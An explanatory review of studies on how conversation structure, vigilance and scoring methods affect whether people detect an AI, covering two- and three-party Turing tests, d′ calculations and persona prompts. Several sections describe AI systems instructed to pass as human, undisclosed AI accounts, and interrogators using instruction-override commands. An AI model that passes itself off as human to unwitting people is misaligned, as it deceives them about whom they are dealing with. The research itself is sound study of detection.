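# How the structure of a conversation affects whether people notice an AI in it

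## What it means to spot an AI in a conversation, and how it is scored

People who talk by text cannot see or hear one another, so they judge who is on the other end from the words, the timing of the replies and what the setting leads them to expect. For most of the history of online chat, they could assume that a person had typed the words. That assumption is less safe now that large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can take part in conversations. Their operators do not always tell the other people involved. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* that AI accounts increasingly join discussions on sites like Reddit and X with no label. An AI that takes part in a conversation is an undisclosed agent if nobody has told the other participants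 that it is an AI.

Suppose three strangers meet in a text chat to agree on which supplies to save from a shipwreck, and one of them is an AI. The two humans may never wonder whether an AI is present. One of them may find a reply oddly quick and let it go, or may ask outright whether anyone is a bot. Or the thought may arise only afterwards, when a researcher asks. Noticing an AI unprompted is different from correctly answering a question about whether one was present, although both are easily called "detection".

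How often people notice an AI depends on the AI itself, the interaction structure, and people's vigilance. Interaction structure means who can talk to whom, how many take part, and whether the person judging can question or compare the others. Vigilance is how much a person is looking out for an AI. Experimenters choose both the structure and the level of vigilance, and their choices have differed greatly.

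### Turing's imitation game

Most of the methods derive from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator, in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y and questions both to work out which is which. The answers are typewritten so that the players' voices don't identify them. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later researchers mostly dropped the man and the woman and had the interrogator look for the human. They kept Turing's names for the roles, so the interrogator asks questions and judges, while a witness, human or AI, answers and is judged. Turing also mentioned a version without the second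 player, which resembles an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by heart.

Researchers still use two versions of the test. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or an AI. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one AI and says which is the human.

### What "interaction structure" includes

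A three-party test consists of two one-to-one chats run side by side, rather than one chat with three participants. In the version reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the interrogator saw a split screen with a separate conversation on each side. Neither witness could read the other's conversation, so the human witness could not react to the AI or argue with it.

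In a group conversation, three or more participants share a chat and all see one another's messages. A group conversation can still be a test, as in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where several humans and several AIs talk in one room and all judge one another. The groups that Yan and colleagues studied also shared a chat, but their members had a job to do and nobody had asked them to look for an AI.

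These designs differ in more than the number of participants. When more people take part, each of them says less, so there is less text to judge any one of them by. A participant can also stay quiet and let the others talk, which a witness in a one-to-one chat can hardly do.

Freedom to question matters at least as much. An interrogator can change the subject without warning, type nonsense, or order the witness to ignore all previous instructions, and Jones and Bergen found that the interrogators who did such things were the most accurate. A member of a working team could try the same, but it would hold up the task and, if the suspicion were wrong, insult a colleague.

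Conversation formats also differ in what they let people compare. An interrogator with a single witness has to compare that witness with a remembered idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen argue that a second witness makes the test harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare its answers with a real person's at the same time. Members of a group can also compare participants, though those participants are usually replying to one another rather than answering the same questions.

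Turn-taking deserves more attention than it gets. Jones and Bergen's interrogators always opened the conversation, and each side could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the AI's replies, with longer delays for longer messages. Under rules like these, the system never has to decide whether to speak. In an open group chat it does, so its silences, interruptions and speed can become clues. Most of those clues disappear in discussion threads that run over several days.

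Finally, the judge may take part in the conversation or only read it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) uses the word "adjudicator" for a judge who only reads the transcript of a finished test. An adjudicator can reread it and doesn't have to keep a conversation going, but has to rely on the questions someone else asked. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, removed the conversation altogether. Their judges read a short story and two written answers to a question about it, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose between them.

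| Design | Voices in one chat | Can the judge question? | What can the judge compare? | Does the judge take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party test | Two | Yes | One witness with a remembered idea of people | Yes |
| Three-party test | Two, in each of two chats | Yes | A human and an AI side by side | Yes |
| Group test | Three or more | Yes, in front of everyone | All the others in the room | Yes |
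| Group task with an undisclosed agent | Three or more | Yes, but the task is about something else | All the others in the room | Yes |
| Reading a transcript | None for the judge | No | Whatever the transcript contains | No |
| Pair of written answers | None | No | A human and an AI side by side | No |

Neighbouring rows of this table often differ in more than one column, because an experimenter who moves from one design to another usually changes several features at once. This is the main reason it is hard to tell whether "groups" or "comparison" make an AI easier or harder to spot.

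### What people know beforehand

Vigilance also varies by degrees, and three of them cover most of the research.

At the highest level of prior knowledge, people know that an AI is present. The interrogator in a three-party test also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is an AI. At the middle level, people know only that an AI may be present. The interrogator in a two-party test is in this position, and could in principle talk only to humans. At the lowest level, nobody has mentioned the possibility of an AI. Yan and colleagues put participants into groups of three to write something creative, discuss an ethical dilemma or rank items for survival, and gave them no hint that a teammate might be an AI. People in this position generally follow what communication researchers call the truth default, the habit of taking others as what they seem to be until something triggers suspicion.

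The lowest level is hard to measure without changing it. Yan and colleagues asked participants after the task whether each teammate had been a human or an AI, with "not sure" as a third option. A person who had never considered that a teammate might be an AI learns from this question that it is possible, then goes back over the conversation in memory and finds something that fits. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran student discussions with and without AI agents. When asked afterwards, 61% of the people whose discussion had contained no AI believed that one had taken part.

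A "yes" when people are asked afterwards whether an AI took part is therefore weak evidence that they noticed it at the time, because the question itself gives them a reason to doubt the conversation. To find out whether they noticed during the conversation, researchers have to look at what they volunteered before that question, such as a remark in the chat, a joke about bots, or an answer to a neutral prompt like "Did anything strike you as unusual?" Researchers also need a comparison group without an AI, because some people suspect bots even when there are none.

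### Chance level and base rate

A score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn and depends on the form of the question. Someone who guesses which of two witnesses is human will be right half the time. Someone who guesses which of seven candidates is the one AI will be right one time in seven, or about 14%. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the general chance level for picking one of m candidates as 1/m. The number of people in the chat does not determine the chance level by itself. If the judge is one of seven participants, there are only six candidates. And if the researcher asks in turn whether each of those six is an AI, the judge answers six separate yes-or-no questions rather than choosing one candidate from six.

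For the three-party test, Jones and Bergen report a win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the AI as the human. The win rate and the interrogators' accuracy add up to 100%, so 60% correct picks mean a win rate of 40%. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%. He did not offer this figure as a pass mark. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard of 50%, at which interrogators do no better than chance.

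A win rate of 50% could mean that the AI is very convincing or that the interrogators were not trying. Jones and Bergen therefore also checked that their interrogators could pick the human over ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A win rate far above 50%, such as 75%, means that interrogators are responding to a real difference between the two witnesses but mistaking which one is human.

Yes-or-no questions need more care, because the chance level then depends on the base rate, which is the share of partners who really are AIs. Let that share be p, and imagine a judge who pays no attention and says "AI" with probability q. This judge will be right in a share

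p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

of cases. When half the partners are AIs this comes to one half whatever q is, which is why experimenters like to balance the two. When 2% of the accounts on a forum are AIs, a person who believes that everybody is human is right 98% of the time and has detected nothing.

Researchers split accuracy into two rates. The hit rate is the share of AIs that the judge calls AIs, and the false alarm rate is the share of humans that the judge calls AIs. An appendix to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), a study of two-party tests, explains that plain accuracy combines success at recognising machines with success at recognising people. An experiment needs both AI and human partners to measure both rates. For example, if participants take an AI for a human 70% of the time, that result is less impressive when they take actual humans for humans 95% of the time.

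The base rate, or the share of accounts that are AIs, matters whenever someone acts on a judgment. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are AIs, and a reader has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The reader would correctly accuse 12 AIs and wrongly accuse 392 people. Only about 3% of the accusations would be correct, compared with 60% in an experiment with equal numbers of AIs and people.

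### Response bias and sensitivity

Judges also differ in how readily they say "AI". Some hesitate to call a stranger a machine, while others have grown suspicious of everyone. This tendency towards one answer regardless of the partner is called response bias, and it raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. Researchers usually want to know a judge's sensitivity, which is how well the judge can tell AIs from humans. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

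The measure comes from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. The theory represents the judge's overall impression of how machine-like each partner was as a number. These numbers vary among humans, because some humans are stiff and formulaic, and they vary among AIs too. If the judge has any ability to tell the two apart, the AIs' numbers are higher on average. The theory treats both sets of numbers as bell curves of the same width and defines d′ as the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The judge sets a cut-off and says "AI" for every partner whose number is above it.

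Now put the centre of the human curve at 0, the centre of the AI curve at d′, and the cut-off at k. Write Φ for the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a point, and z for its inverse, which turns a share back into a point, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.6) = 0.25. The hit rate is the part of the AI curve above the cut-off, Φ(d′ − k). The false alarm rate is the part of the human curve above it, Φ(−k). Applying z to both and subtracting makes k disappear:

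d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

This is the formula for a yes-or-no judgment. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. For a judge who leans neither way and meets as many AIs as humans, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 to 84%. The bias has a measure of its own,

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

which is 0 for a judge without a leaning, positive for one who prefers to answer "human" and negative for one who prefers "AI".

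Three invented judges, each of whom meets equal numbers of AIs and humans, show what the separation is good for.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | AIs taken for humans | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Judge B | 22% | 10% | 78% | 56% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Judge C | 25% | 5% | 75% | 60% | 0.97 | 1.16 |

Judges A and B are equally good at telling machines from people, but B is less willing to call someone an AI, so an AI would pass as human nearly twice as often with B as with A. Judge C has the same overall accuracy as A but almost twice the sensitivity. A reader who saw only the share of AIs taken for humans would get both comparisons wrong.

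### Choosing one out of two, or one out of many

In a three-party test there is no cut-off to set. The interrogator has two impressions and calls the less machine-like witness the human. The choice is right whenever the AI's number comes out above the human's. The difference between two independent bell-curve numbers is itself a bell curve, here with its centre at d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2). Turned round:

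d′ = √2 · z(share correct)

The √2 makes results from the two kinds of test comparable, but not everyone includes it. Zhao and colleagues also had judges choose between two answers. They counted "first" as a hit when the answer the judge was looking for came first and as a false alarm when it came second, then subtracted the z values as in a yes-or-no task. For a judge with no preference for either position, the result is √2 times too large for the yes-or-no scale. Comparing their values with those from yes-or-no studies therefore requires dividing them by √2, which turns 1.0 into 0.71.

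When a judge must pick one AI out of m candidates, the AI's number has to beat those of all m − 1 humans at once. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, give the share correct as

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

with the integral running over the whole line. Here φ(x − d′) is the height of the AI's bell curve at the point x, and Φ(x)^(m−1) is the probability that every one of the humans falls below that point. The integral adds this up over all the values the AI might produce. With m = 2 it reduces to the formula for a choice between two. For larger m nobody can solve it for d′ by hand, so Hacker and Ratcliff computed a table.

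If people in a hypothetical study are right 60% of the time, we can't judge their ability without knowing what question they were answering.

| Form of the question | Chance level | d′ if 60% are correct | Share correct if d′ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, no bias, half the partners AIs | 50% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Which of two? | 50% | 0.36 | 64% |
| Which of seven? | 14% | 1.56 | 26% |

The yes-or-no figure is z(0.6) − z(0.4), or 0.253 + 0.253. The figure for a choice between two is 1.414 × 0.253. The figure for one of seven comes from Hacker and Ratcliff's table. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, fitted a shortcut formula to that table, and it confirms the figure. With m = 7 options and a proportion correct of P = 0.6, the formula multiplies ln[(m − 1)·P/(1 − P)] = ln 9 = 2.197 by 0.86 − 0.085·ln(m − 1) = 0.708 to get 1.55.

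So the same 60% reflects modest ability in one study and considerable ability in another. The last column instead holds the judge's ability fixed at 0.5. That judge will look slightly better in a three-party test than in a two-party one, because two witnesses supply more evidence than one, and much worse when picking from seven. A difference in raw percentages between two designs may therefore have nothing to do with the people or the AI.

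### What the conversions take for granted

This scoring assumes that judges' impressions of human partners and of AI partners each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and they note that testing it requires judges to rate their confidence as well as answer yes or no. The assumption may not hold in conversations. Chakraborty and colleagues found that comments from a generic AI in simulated discussions resembled one another far more than human comments did, and AI partners who all sound alike may well leave a narrower spread of impressions.

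Forced choices require a judge with no prior preference among the candidates, such as for the left half of the screen or for whoever spoke first. Knoblauch's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, the manual page for a function in the statistics program R, states that the formula for picking one of m candidates also requires the impressions they make on the judge to be independent of one another. Two separate chats come close to meeting this requirement. In a group conversation, people pick up one another's tone and exchange messages with the AI, and one odd message can change how everyone else looks, so a d′ computed for a choice among group members is better read as a rough guide.

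When judges meet only a few partners, some may make no mistakes, which gives them a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0 and makes d′ infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov say the most common remedy is to change only the extreme rates: for n partners of one kind, a rate of 0 becomes 0.5/n and a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* instead corrects every judge's rates, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of partners of each kind. But someone who met one AI and one human and got both right then scores a d′ of 1.35, the highest score possible with one partner of each kind. Pooling everyone's answers avoids this ceiling but distorts d′ when people differ in bias. Judges A and B above each have a d′ of 0.51, but their pooled answers give 0.45.

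When participants can answer "not sure", researchers must decide how to count those answers. Yan and colleagues divide the number of "AI" answers by all judgments of AI teammates, including the unsure ones, so in effect an unsure participant counts as one who did not say "AI". A Finnish Turing test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), instead uses the identification ratio, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of all answers, including undecided ones. The ratio runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is the chance level. For example, 60 right and 40 wrong answers give 0.20, and so do 45 right, 25 wrong and 30 undecided, although the definite answers were right 60% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second.

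A d′ of zero also doesn't show why the judges failed. Zhao and colleagues separate two possible reasons. The human and AI texts may be so alike that no observer could tell them apart, or the judges may miss or misread clues that are there. To find out which, they train a simple statistical model on countable features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. If the model can sort the texts and people cannot, the clues were there. This matters in practice because people may learn to use clues they have been overlooking, but training cannot help if there are none.

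## Tests in which one person questions a partner to find the machine

An interrogator in a Turing test expects an AI, has no other task and can ask anything. People who cannot find the AI under these conditions are unlikely to notice it when they are concentrating on something else.

For decades, judges nearly always identified the machine. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its medal for fooling half the judges (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, *A Rigorous Turing Test*, 2026). In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a London event that it was human. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and critics objected that judges would excuse bad English and gaps in knowledge in such a boy. Chatbots built on large language models are far more fluent, but their designers still choose a character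 for them carefully.

### "Human or Not?"

The largest test so far was an online game by AI21 Labs, a company that builds language models. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people took part in over 10 million conversations in the game's first month. Each player chatted with an unknown partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Player and partner took turns, with at most 100 characters and 20 seconds for each message, so each usually sent only four or five messages.

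The designers gave every bot a persona prompt describing a character for the model to play, with a name, an age, a job and a writing style that often included slang and bad spelling. They also gave the bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and made some of them leave the conversation when a player was offensive.

Players correctly identified their partners in 68% of games overall, 60% of games against bots and 73% of games against people. Counting a detected bot as a hit, the false alarm rate was 27% and d′ was about 0.87. The percentages imply that roughly 40% of the partners were bots, so the overall score of 68% is only modestly better than the 60% or so that a player would get by always answering "human".

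Some of the false alarms occurred because nobody had told the human partners to seem human, and many of them posed as bots for fun. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in the messages that people wrote. Being fooled by this prank is different from mistaking ordinary human conversation for a machine's.

Jannai and colleagues also sorted conversations by what the player did. The last two columns below convert their percentages into sensitivity and response bias (c). A positive c means that players leaned towards answering "human".

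| What the player did | Bots recognised | Humans recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| Asked for things an AI usually refuses | 64.9% | 74.8% | 1.05 | 0.14 |

Polite players were no worse than average at telling people from machines, but they answered "human" more readily, which explains their low percentages in the first column. The same was true of players who brought up trends. Rude players and those who made forbidden requests did somewhat better with both human and machine partners. These figures are pooled from people who chose their own tactics, so they reflect the players at least as much as the tactics.

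### One witness at a time

The game's designers couldn't control who played, how often or how seriously. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a smaller experiment that controlled these things. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them at random into five groups. One group served as human witnesses, with instructions to persuade the interrogator that they were human. Interrogators in the other four groups each had one five-minute chat with a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the rule-based chatbot ELIZA. Nobody played twice, so nobody could learn from an earlier game. The persona prompt for both GPT models described a young person who writes tersely, doesn't take the game very seriously, uses slang and makes spelling mistakes.

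The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because 54% is not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance.

In a two-party test, the rate at which interrogators judge the AI human should be compared with the rate for real people, not with 50%. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would call them human equally often, and the actual interrogators in this experiment called people human 67% of the time. GPT-4's rate was significantly lower. The two rates give a d′ of 0.34, compared with 1.21 for ELIZA, so the interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people, but only slightly. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) makes the same comparison for two-party tests in general, and treats 50% as the mark of a perfect imitation only in three-party tests.

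A later model, GPT-4o, did meet this second standard. The published version of the study, also titled *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and real people in 71%.

### Two witnesses side by side

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 158 Prolific workers, with an average age of 39, for their three-party test. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and got no feedback between rounds. After exclusions, 1,023 split-screen games remained, each lasting up to five minutes. The median conversation had eight messages.

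The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, each tested with a persona prompt and a minimal prompt, and GPT-4o and ELIZA as weaker comparisons. The persona prompt instructed the model to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The minimal prompt instructed the model, which was about to take part in a Turing test, to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also contained the rules of the game, recent news and facts participants would know, such as the rate of pay or the current psychology courses.

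The table gives the AI witnesses' win rates.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt identified the human in only 27% of games, far below the 50% expected by chance. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators rely on their own ideas of how humans and AIs write, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than an actual person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

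Llama with the persona prompt had an overall win rate of 56%, close to the 50% expected if judges were guessing. But that figure averages two groups of judges whose results were almost twenty points apart, and among Prolific workers the model beat real people significantly more often than not. An average close to 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that every group of judges is guessing.

Undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers against every AI witness. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, for instance by asking a fellow student about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The AI's persona, a slangy 19-year-old, may also have mattered. It competed with real students in one study and mostly with people in their thirties and forties in the other, so interrogators who expected a human to sound young would have been misled more often in the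 Prolific study. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over their classmates more than two-thirds of the time.

### How much the persona prompt matters

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one set of instructions and 73% with the other. In *UC San Diego's AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Critics make a similar point when they credit whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen had chosen theirs as the best of five prompts in a preliminary study with seven models, so 73% is the win rate with a carefully selected prompt. Temtsin and colleagues go further and compare the persona in the two-party test, who knew little and was bad at maths, with the Ukrainian boy of 2014.

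Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, including ELIZA, which follows a script that people wrote. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) try to make models more humanlike by learning from the cues in these transcripts. Finally, Jones and Bergen argue that an excuse for bad answers is not enough in a three-party test, because the machine has to look more human than the real person beside it.

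This last reply is weaker than the others. Style was the most common reason interrogators gave for their choices, and if they choose by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person with the wrong one. But the objection is also weaker now, because a newer model has written its own persona. For the Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context*, run in May 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write a prompt for the imitator. They used that prompt, adding only the previous dialogue and a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Of 36 judges, who saw the two answers to each question side by side, 17 ended up right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The researchers had predicted that Finns would catch the model, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn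 from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language.

With only 33 definite answers, a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 67% would fit this result, so it cannot rule out that the judges had some ability to spot the machine. It does suggest that a strong imitation no longer depends on a researcher's ingenuity. The prompting objection matters little for whether people notice undisclosed agents, because someone who wants an AI to pass as human will instruct it to do so.

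### Longer conversations

Because five minutes shared between two witnesses is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute games that nobody could end early. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. In 396 games, the win rates were 59.3% for GPT-5 with the persona prompt, 55.6% for Llama with the same prompt and 16.8% for ELIZA.

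Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause their first result. They are right about passing, since interrogators with more time still did no better than chance against either language model. But the extra time may have helped them a little. Llama is the only language model in both versions, and the fair comparison is with the Prolific workers in the first study. On that comparison, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in five-minute conversations to 56% in fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be chance, but both go in the same direction, and the pattern fits interrogators who were misled after five minutes and unsure after fifteen.

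The five-minute games provide a second, weaker piece of evidence: accuracy against Llama rose with the length of the game, while accuracy against ELIZA fell. Interrogators could stop when they liked, and those who immediately recognized ELIZA as a machine had no reason to go on, so interrogators may often have been struggling already in the long games against ELIZA. In the 15-minute version, where nobody could choose the length, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

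Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result, with interrogators correctly identifying GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. These were three-party tests held in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the interrogator and the human witness in separate rooms. Interrogators first practised with the chat software, then took as long as they wanted, on average about 14 minutes. As a benchmark, the researchers also staged Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games, so by Turing's own comparison the machine was a much worse impostor than the men.

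Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other researchers' models passed because of short time limits, but their own data give little support to this. The length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and interrogators correctly identified the machine in all four of the games against it that ended within five minutes. The prompt is a likelier explanation for the difference. It told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, write no more than two sentences and ask few questions, but also to make frequent grammatical errors, a combination that would stand out in a student. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt, which resembled this witness more than the slangy GPT-4.5 did, also lost most of its games in Jones and Bergen's test, even though those games lasted only five minutes.

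The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but participants also answered another judge's questions in the same session, and the median judge asked only five questions. In none of these experiments did people talk with the same partner for hours, let alone for the weeks a fraudster might spend courting a victim.

### Which questions went with success

In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, interrogators mostly chatted. They made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked the witness outright whether it was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but they rarely did either. Their accuracy was among the lowest when they asked about the weather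 or human experiences.

Odd messages may work because a model is trained on countless ordinary conversations and fewer in which a partner types gibberish. A command to ignore previous instructions may work because only a machine has such instructions. In a three-party test, the human witness also gets the odd message, and a baffled or annoyed reply may show which witness is human. Questions about love or the wind on one's face, by contrast, are easy for a model because its training text contains many descriptions of such things.

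The correlation doesn't establish any of this, because interrogators picked their own strategies, and those who thought of attacking the model's instructions may have been better judges whatever they asked. Undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers in games with almost every strategy, which suggests that accuracy depended partly on who was asking.

Suspicion can also come before the tactic. In the two-party test, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but Jones and Bergen point out that people tend to make the accusation once they have already made up their minds. People may likewise try nonsense on a witness they already suspect. Averages over all games also mix strong and weak opponents. If ELIZA's canned replies provoke people into saying strange things, saying strange things will look more effective than it is, because those games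 were easy to win.

The rankings of question types also differ between tests. Interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time in the two-party test, among the best results there, but their accuracy was among the worst in the three-party test. The models, judges and design all differed between the two tests, so it is hard to say why. To find out whether a question improves accuracy, researchers would have to randomly assign interrogators to ask either that question or a different one, then compare how often each group is right.

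The evidence about misleading clues is more consistent. In "Human or Not?", players recognised bots only 54.7% of the time in conversations where someone commented on spelling, compared with 60% overall. The designers had told many of the bots to misspell. In the Finnish test, half the judges looked first at language, mainly at whether an answer used colloquial forms. Judgments on linguistic grounds scored −0.35 on the identification ratio, where 0 is chance, so they were worse than chance. Judgments based on the judges' knowledge or beliefs about the limits of language models scored +0.29, but there were only 24 of these and the figure just misses statistical significance. The categories are also rough, because the two researchers who sorted the judgments initially disagreed about 39% of them. Still, it makes sense that slang and typing errors are poor evidence of a human, because anyone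 who writes a persona prompt can ask for them.

### Does a second witness help the interrogator?

Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for a machine partly because interrogators can compare the witnesses, and partly because it prevents one kind of response bias. An interrogator with one witness may call everybody human, but one who knows that exactly one of two witnesses is human cannot make that mistake. They cite two earlier three-party tests, the New Zealand experiment and a set of ten games with ChatGPT-4, in which interrogators caught older models about nine times out of ten or more. Neither test had a two-party version for comparison, so the high detection rates may be due to the model or the prompt rather than the three-party format.

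Jones and Bergen tested ELIZA with Prolific workers in both designs, which allows a rough check of whether a second witness helps. In the two-party test, interrogators were right about ELIZA 78% of the time and about humans 67% of the time, an average of 72.5%. In the five-minute three-party test they were right 73% of the time, so the second witness did not improve raw accuracy. Given the d′ of 1.21 in the two-party test, they should have been right about 80% of the time when choosing between two witnesses, even without any special benefit from comparison.

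The shortfall could be due to chance, since there were only 73 of these three-party games. It could also have happened because interrogators had to split five minutes and their attention between two conversations. In the 15-minute version, which gave them more time for each witness, accuracy against ELIZA rose to 83%, close to the expected figure.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested identical models in both formats and report that an ordinary language model passed with one chat window and failed with two. But the two versions also differed in other ways. People in the one-window version had two minutes and were paid a fixed 50 cents. Those in the two-window version had five minutes, had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and could double their pay by correctly identifying the AI. The one-window version also had no human partners,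 so it could not show how often its judges would have mistaken a real person for an AI. The experiment shows that a stricter test as a whole catches more machines, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to the second window.

Comparison may also sometimes help the machine. An interrogator who questions a single witness can accept either a dull human or a lively AI as human. When there are two witnesses, the interrogator must reject one, and the real person loses if the AI comes closer to what the interrogator expects of a person, as happened in most games against GPT-4.5.

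### Effort, expertise and acquaintance

Rahimov and colleagues doubt that the participants in Jones and Bergen's test were trying hard. The participants received no bonus for a correct answer, took no quiz on the rules, and switched between asking and answering. Nearly a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign of a problem with the test.

Guessing alone would not have produced ELIZA's low win rate or GPT-4.5's high one. Some of the people who judged ELIZA to be human also had reasons for their choice. One explained that an AI would not be so rude, which was a reasonable belief about modern chatbots but wrong about a program from the 1960s.

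The effort of the human witnesses is harder to check. A bored witness who types only a few words makes any machine opponent seem more human by comparison, and the ELIZA check reveals this only if the witness does badly enough to lose to ELIZA too. Rahimov and colleagues paid the bonus to the human witness as well as the interrogator, and in *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) offered all the players cash prizes in games without an AI. Neither experiment varied the payment while holding everything else constant, so the size of the effect of payment is unknown.

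Another objection is that the judges were laypeople. In Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. These were self-ratings, however, and a psychology student who uses ChatGPT every day is not an expert in how it fails. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from their games against the machine because Turing had said that the judges should not be experts on machines. Practice may matter more than knowledge. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each answer whether they had been right reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for those who were not. They were choosing between written texts rather than questioning anyone, but *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reports that schoolchildren also improved with practice in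 a live group game. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could not learn from their mistakes in this way because they were never told how they had done.

All these conversations were typed, which hides the voice and the face. Human evaluators still did fairly well with speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), classifying 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Video may not help people detect AI for much longer. In a test by the American company Tavus, 26 of 54 people took its AI for a real person after a one-minute video call, according to the Chinese news report *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (上观新闻, 2026).

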